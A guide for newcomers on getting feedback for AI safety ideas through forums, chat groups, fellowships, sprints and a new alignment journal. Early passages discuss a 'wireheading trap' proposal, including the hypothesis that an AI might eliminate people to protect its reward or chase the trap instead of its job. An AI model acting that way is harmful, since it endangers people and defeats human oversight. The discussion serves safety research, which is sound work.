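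Earlier threads devoted to rough ideas produced better criticism. In *Half-baked AI Safety ideas thread* (2022), one person proposed a "wireheading trap", an action that gives an AI an enormous reward but that only a dangerously capable AI could perform. The example was carving an insult into Mount Everest in letters ten metres high. An AI that could do this would collect its reward and stop pursuing other goals.

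The author named two problems with the idea. The AI might wipe people out to stop them interfering with its reward, or it might waste all its time on the trap before it was capable of carrying it out. One commenter developed the first problem, pointing out that an AI that cared about the state of the world would want to get rid of anyone who might erase the writing. The commenter suggested rewarding a combined action instead, in which the AI carves the letters and then shuts itself down. This did not solve the second problem, the commenter added, and they suggested a partial remedy but didn't know how to make it reliable. The exchange is an example of the builder/breaker method.

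Elsewhere in the same thread, someone proposed rewarding an AI for being predictable to its human overseers. They wrote that the idea was almost certainly wrong but that they didn't know how, and they got no visible reply. The difference may be luck, but responding to a suspected flaw is easier than searching for one from scratch.

*AGI Safety FAQ / all-dumb-questions-allowed thread*, also from June 2022, was for basic questions. Its rules required no background reading and prohibited berating anyone for not doing any. Questions of the form "but why can't we just do ABC?", which is how many first proposals begin, were especially welcome. Newcomers can still learn from the answers, but a new question may not get a reply. LessWrong's moderators encourage comments on old posts and design the site to make them visible, although users warn that such comments often go unanswered.

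Quick takes suit ideas too rough for a full post. *No, you need to write clearer* recommends quick takes and Discord servers for timely reactions, because LessWrong as a whole is better suited to finished writing than to quick feedback. The EA Forum's introduction for newcomers, *New?*, says a person's first interaction there probably shouldn't be a post, since the forum's norms take time to learn.

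### Slack and Discord groups

Chat groups don't require a formal first post. The directory *In-person AI safety communities* also listed online groups as of May 2026. The table shows those most relevant to someone with a proposal.

| Group | What it is for | Activity | Who may join |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Slack | General topics, specific fields and local groups | Very active | No restriction listed |
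| Rob Miles AI Safety (Discord) | AI safety and the AISafety.info site | Very active | No restriction listed |
| EleutherAI (Discord) | Open-source AI research, with a strong focus on alignment | Very active | No restriction listed |
| Mech Interp Discord | Projects and reading groups on the inner workings of models | Very active | No restriction listed |
| AI Safety Telegram Group | Three channels, one of them for technical discussion | Very active | No restriction listed |
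| AI Safety Discussion (Facebook) | AI advances and safety | Semi-active | Mainly people with machine-learning experience or familiar with AI safety |
| BlueDot Impact Community (Slack) | People taking or teaching BlueDot's AI safety courses | Very active | By invitation |
| Alignment Ecosystem Slack | People building up the field | Inactive | By invitation |

The AI Alignment Slack is the obvious first choice for a general proposal. It is the largest of the real-time groups, with thousands of members according to *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*. A question about a model's internal workings would fit better in the Mech Interp Discord, where people already run projects on the subject.

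There don't seem to be any published figures on how often researchers in these groups answer newcomers, and a high activity rating could reflect announcements and conversation among friends. To find out for a particular group, an author can read a week of messages in the relevant channel before posting.

### Wording the request

A first post should let a moderator see the point within a minute and give a reader something small to answer. It is enough to include the claim, the closest earlier work, the strongest argument, the suspected weak point and one question. The invented example below is about the wireheading trap.

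> I think we could make an AI switch itself off when it becomes able to hack its own reward. We would give it one harmless action that earns more than anything else it could do, but only if it shuts down immediately afterwards. The closest earlier version I found is the "wireheading trap" in the 2022 thread of half-baked safety ideas, where a reply suggested adding the shutdown. The best argument for the idea is that the AI would have no reason to protect its reward from people, because the reward is for the action and not for anything that happens later. I suspect the idea fails because the AI would spend all its time trying to reach the trap instead of doing its job. Is there a known way to keep the trap unattractive until the AI is dangerous?

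The example is under 150 words long, so it could be posted unchanged in an open thread or a Slack channel. Readers who know of a relevant paper can reply with a link, and others can challenge the argument about protecting the reward. If nobody answers, the author can post it elsewhere and won't have spent weeks on a long essay.

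## Getting a reviewer or mentor through programmes, research sprints and journals

Programmes and journals have organisers, mentors or paid reviewers who have agreed to read what people send them, whereas nobody on a forum or in a chat channel has to answer a stranger. However, most programmes want applicants to join a mentor's project, so a newcomer with their own proposal has fewer options than the number of programmes suggests.

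### Leading a project at AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp is a three-month online programme in which teams work on research projects, and it invites outsiders to propose and lead them. For the camp that ran from January to April 2026, applicants could submit up to two ideas using a template. The organiser whose ideas best matched the proposal commented on it, and the camp also asked former project leads and a few other trusted people for comments. Everyone who applied by 28 September 2025 was guaranteed at least one individual call about their proposal. They then had until 19 October to revise it, and the organisers judged only the revised version.

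Even rejected applicants should therefore have received some critique, with time to respond before the decision. None of the other programmes below seems to promise this. How much help applicants got after the first call depended on how many people applied.

Project leads needed some research experience. A year of a PhD, an earlier AI safety research programme or an internship at an AI safety organisation was enough, and other research could count. A physicist or economist new to alignment might therefore qualify, but someone who has never done research probably wouldn't. Leads also had to spend at least ten hours a week on the camp, which had no money for stipends. The idea didn't have to be original or fully worked out, as long as the applicant understood it and cited its source, so the camp is unusually suitable for someone who has just learned that others had their idea first.

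AI Safety Camp doesn't seem to publish how many people apply to lead projects, so the chance of acceptance is hard to estimate. The camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* reports 159 participants in the ninth camp, which two people ran. While raising money for the 2026 edition, the camp expected to host about 40 projects and more than 150 people. One organiser coordinated the conceptual and technical research, and another the projects to stop or pause AI development.

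In past years, AI Safety Camp opened applications to lead a project in September, but there doesn't seem to be a public call for a 2027 camp. Early in 2026, it was still seeking donations for its twelfth edition, including up to $126,000 for basic costs. It also planned to examine applicants' research assumptions more rigorously, which would make applying more useful to someone who mainly wants criticism. Anyone interested can email the organisers to ask whether the next camp is going ahead.

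### Programmes built around mentors

MATS is a full-time fellowship that pairs newer researchers with mentors at organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research. According to its *Summer 2025* page, fellows and mentors develop research directions together, and fellows become more independent over time. A fellow may be able to raise their own idea with a mentor, but MATS selects researchers and does not offer to review proposals.

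MATS says the first application form for summer 2026 took one to two hours. Applicants who passed that stage then had reference checks, coding tests, work tests or interviews, depending on which mentors they had chosen. On its *Winter 2026* page, MATS warns that using an LLM to write any part of an application may lead to disqualification, unless a form or test explicitly allows it. MATS expected 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, its largest round, according to its *Summer 2026* page. It doesn't seem to have published the number of applicants.

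MATS says it gives fellows a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 for computing, free housing and food, and travel costs. It also reports that over 80% of fellows receive an extension of 6 to 12 months, with continued mentoring and funding.

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is easier to combine with a job because it is part-time and remote. Applicants choose from a list of mentors' projects, which had more than 130 entries for spring 2026. SPAR advises people to apply for projects that match their skills, since mentors often want something specific, such as a particular programming language. It also suggests avoiding the most popular projects, one of which drew 249 applications in autumn 2025.

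A SPAR organiser has mentioned 1,500 applications, probably for a single round. If that was the autumn 2025 round, for which SPAR expected to accept over 200 people, roughly one applicant in seven would have got a place. SPAR offers general advice on coping with rejection, but neither it nor MATS seems to give rejected applicants individual feedback.

Someone with their own proposal could still use SPAR's list to find mentors working on the same problem. For example, a person who wants to penalise unauthorised computing might join a project on detecting it and learn why the problem is hard. They would get regular feedback, but on the mentor's question rather than their own proposal.

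Three smaller programmes have different arrangements. LASR Labs puts people in supervised teams to write a technical paper. Sci.STEPS offers free conversations with a scientist, who may suggest contacts or programmes. Two of its mentors for 2026 focused on AI safety. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* lets people choose their own project, but it covers AI governance, so a proposal for a training method would probably not fit.

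| Programme | Whose project | Time | Latest round with published dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | The applicant's own, for project leads | At least 10 hours a week, online | January to April 2026 |
| MATS | Developed with a mentor | Full-time for 10 weeks, in Berkeley or London | 28 September to 4 December 2026 |
| SPAR | A mentor's | 5 to 20 hours a week, online | 16 February to 16 May 2026 |
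| LASR Labs | A supervised team's | 13 weeks, full-time | 11 January to 9 April 2027 |
| Sci.STEPS | No project required | Six meetings over three months, online | February to April 2026 |
| GovAI | The fellow's own, on governance | Three months in London | 18 January to 9 April 2027 |

### Apart Research's weekend sprints

A newcomer who can't pass these admissions tests, or doesn't want to wait for the next round, can try a sprint. Apart Research runs weekend hackathons where teams work on a research idea and submit the result. It uses them to find people for two more selective stages, the Studio and the Fellowship. It selects people by what they produce, which helps those with few credentials.

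Entrants to a research sprint can try out their own idea if it fits the event's theme, and judges score the entries. At a 2026 biosecurity sprint, for example, a panel of more than 40 judges assessed novelty, impact, rigour and clarity. The organisers also arranged to check entries for dangerous information before publishing them, so a sprint with similar rules may suit someone who is nervous about posting an idea openly.

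After a sprint, Apart Research invites some teams to turn their entry into a polished blog post. Its *Blogpost Studio Application* gives them about two weeks and offers feedback on the post, which also serves as their application to the Studio. It is less clear what the other teams receive beyond a score. A team that wants criticism could end its report with a question about its weakest step, as in a forum post, but the judges may not have time to answer.

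Apart Research's Fellowship is for developing a sprint project into peer-reviewed research. Apart says it lasts 12 to 24 weeks and includes support from a research project manager. Some of Apart's other fellowships work more like SPAR. For example, *Applications open for the Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship* (2026) invited people to join mentors' projects part-time.

By November 2025, Apart had counted over 5,000 participants, 45 hackathons and 485 reports, and it doesn't seem to have published newer totals. That is about ten participants per report, so many people who signed up probably never submitted one.

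There is little evidence about the quality of the comments. *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* draws on two surveys of attendees at one local site, with 16 and 9 responses. Participants praised their teammates and the atmosphere, and one described the organisers as helpful "although not technical". This is encouraging for newcomers who want collaborators, but those who need an expert to find flaws in their proposal shouldn't expect that from the local organisers.

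Apart also launched an alpha version of AI Safety Ideas in 2022, a website where people could browse and add research ideas. Apart's later account of its programmes describes a path from sprint to Studio to Fellowship and doesn't include the site. There doesn't seem to be any recent evidence that researchers respond to proposals there, so it is a poor place to wait for feedback.

### AI-Plans and its critique events

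AI-Plans is a website designed to provide feedback that sprints may not. People post alignment plans, and others criticise them. According to AI-Plans, the author can choose which criticisms to address and then publish a new version, so the site works like a public version of the builder/breaker method. By its own undated count, the site had more than 180 plans.

It also held "critique-a-thons", in which people competed to write the best criticism. AI-Plans' *Looking for judges for critiques of Alignment Plans* reported that one event had produced more than 40 critiques. The organisers had narrowed these down to 11 and were asking LessWrong readers to help judge them. Volunteers had apparently written criticism faster than the organisers could find experts to assess it.

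The judges for a December 2023 event included Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Ramana Kumar of DeepMind, according to AI-Plans. The events drew over 110 submissions in total, and the judges assessed them without seeing who wrote them. A newcomer could therefore have a well-known researcher judge their critique on its merits. The events also gave people a reason to look for faults in other people's plans, which forums rarely do.

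But these totals don't measure whether the criticisms were right or whether they helped any author improve a plan. Ruby, an early commenter on AI-Plans, objected to the format. If a critic points out that a plan depends on an uncertain assumption, the right response may be to investigate the assumption, but asking for a revised plan encourages the author to avoid it instead.

The site later ranked plans by subtracting each plan's total vulnerability score from its total strength score. This seems a poor way to judge an alignment proposal, because a plan with many small strengths could rank well despite a flaw that ruins it. Authors would learn more from the individual criticisms than from the ranking.

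AI-Plans may also be less active than it was. Its *Join the AI Alignment Evals Hackathon* advertised an event in January and February 2025 about testing the values of AI models, but there don't seem to be any critique events from 2026. Newcomers can check the dates of the latest criticisms before posting a plan there.

### The Alignment Journal

The newest option is *The Alignment Journal*, which pays its reviewers. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced on 22 October that it was open for submissions. Authors needed an invitation during an earlier trial stage but no longer do.

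Alignment Journal's eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions and usually recruit another editor to manage each paper's review. The journal also has seven advisers, including Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the report behind the latent-knowledge contest, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. It says advisers give strategic advice and don't normally handle papers, so Christiano is unlikely to read a submission.

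A paper must be correct, improve our understanding of intelligent systems and be worth some alignment researchers' time now. The editors reject work that clearly fails these criteria before it reaches reviewers. Common examples include research agendas and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and training techniques justified mainly by their performance. Many newcomers' proposals would fall into these groups.

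A newcomer has a better chance with a narrower paper. The journal accepts conceptual arguments that are "precise enough to be wrong", and its editors want more negative results, such as counterexamples to claimed guarantees and refutations of published work. Someone who follows Arbital's suggestion and finds a flaw in an existing proposal could therefore submit it, if readers can learn something general from it.

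The author must first post the paper under their own name on a recognised preprint site, such as arXiv, SSRN or PhilPapers. A LessWrong post isn't enough. They also can't publish the same work in another journal or conference. The journal is meant to be free for authors and readers.

Before its launch, Alignment Journal set out a tentative review process. Reviewers stay anonymous while they discuss the paper privately with its authors, and the journal normally names the reviewers if it accepts the paper. One reviewer then writes a public summary of the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. Authors who can't accept the summary may withdraw the paper. Authors and reviewers may use LLMs but remain responsible for what they submit.

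The plan was to pay most reviewers between $500 and $2,000. One suggested scale was $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with another $100 for each week the reviewer finished before a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper, finished a week early, would earn $600. In a trial for the proceedings of a 2025 alignment conference, the organisers budgeted about $850 a paper. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to reply to authors afterwards, which is a drawback for authors who want a discussion.

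Paying reviewers hasn't ended the shortage either. Alignment Journal's home page has listed four papers under review. Two had no reviewers yet, one had one of its two reviewers, and one had two of its three. It is too early to judge the journal's speed from so few papers, some of which may have arrived recently.

One of the four, *Superalignment Anti-Literature Review*, could help newcomers who never submit anything. It covers the limitations of more than twenty methods for controlling superintelligent AI, including shutdown buttons, debate between AIs, keeping an AI in a sandbox and using AI to automate alignment research. Newcomers can check whether their idea is among them before asking anyone to read it.

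### Whether mentoring improves ideas

Wentworth, who compiled the list of commonly reinvented ideas, had the impression that a group of about a dozen people at MATS in 2022 gained roughly three years of progress. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because he was judging people he had mentored himself, MATS had already selected them, and he had no similar group without a mentor to compare them with. The three-year figure also depends on his rough estimate that newcomers usually need about five years to start doing useful work.

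MATS has since published figures for many more people. It reports that 75% of those who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security, and that its researchers produced over 215 publications in four years. These figures measure careers and output. MATS chooses people who do well in tests and interviews, so some would have succeeded anyway. It also pays participants and introduces them to possible employers, so others may have benefited more from the contacts than from criticism of their ideas.

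Individual accounts have the same limitation. In the discussion of *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, someone who took part in 2021–22 recalled learning a lot and becoming more committed to the field. They found MATS more valuable, which didn't surprise them because it was full-time and in person. They were judging the effect on their own development, and a person can benefit a great deal from a programme without fixing the flaws in their original idea.

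AI Safety Camp could test fairly directly how feedback affects ideas, because it receives a first draft of each proposal and a revised version a few weeks later. Independent researchers could grade both without knowing which came first. This wouldn't separate the effect of the comments from the effect of more time to think, unless some applicants revised their drafts before receiving comments. The camp doesn't seem to have published such a comparison.

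The graders would also need to be people who hadn't learned the same objections as the mentors. Otherwise they could miss the problem of deference that Radford Neal raised. If a student gives up a good idea because a mentor wrongly dismissed it, the mentor will think the student has improved, and graders with the same objections could too. Wentworth's three-year estimate can't rule this out, because he judged progress by his own view of which ideas are bad.

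Wentworth prefers criticism from peers. I think this reduces the pressure to defer, since it is easier to argue with another beginner than with a famous researcher who may later write a reference. But I think it does little about shared errors, because peers in the same programme often read the same material and may repeat the same mistaken objection with equal confidence.

The pressure is probably greatest where a mentor chooses both the project and the people who join it. Someone who applies to lead a project at AI Safety Camp may get feedback from several readers, and can learn from their disagreements which objections are debatable. Someone with only one mentor can ask for a specific case in which the idea fails, then show that case to a researcher who takes a different approach to alignment.
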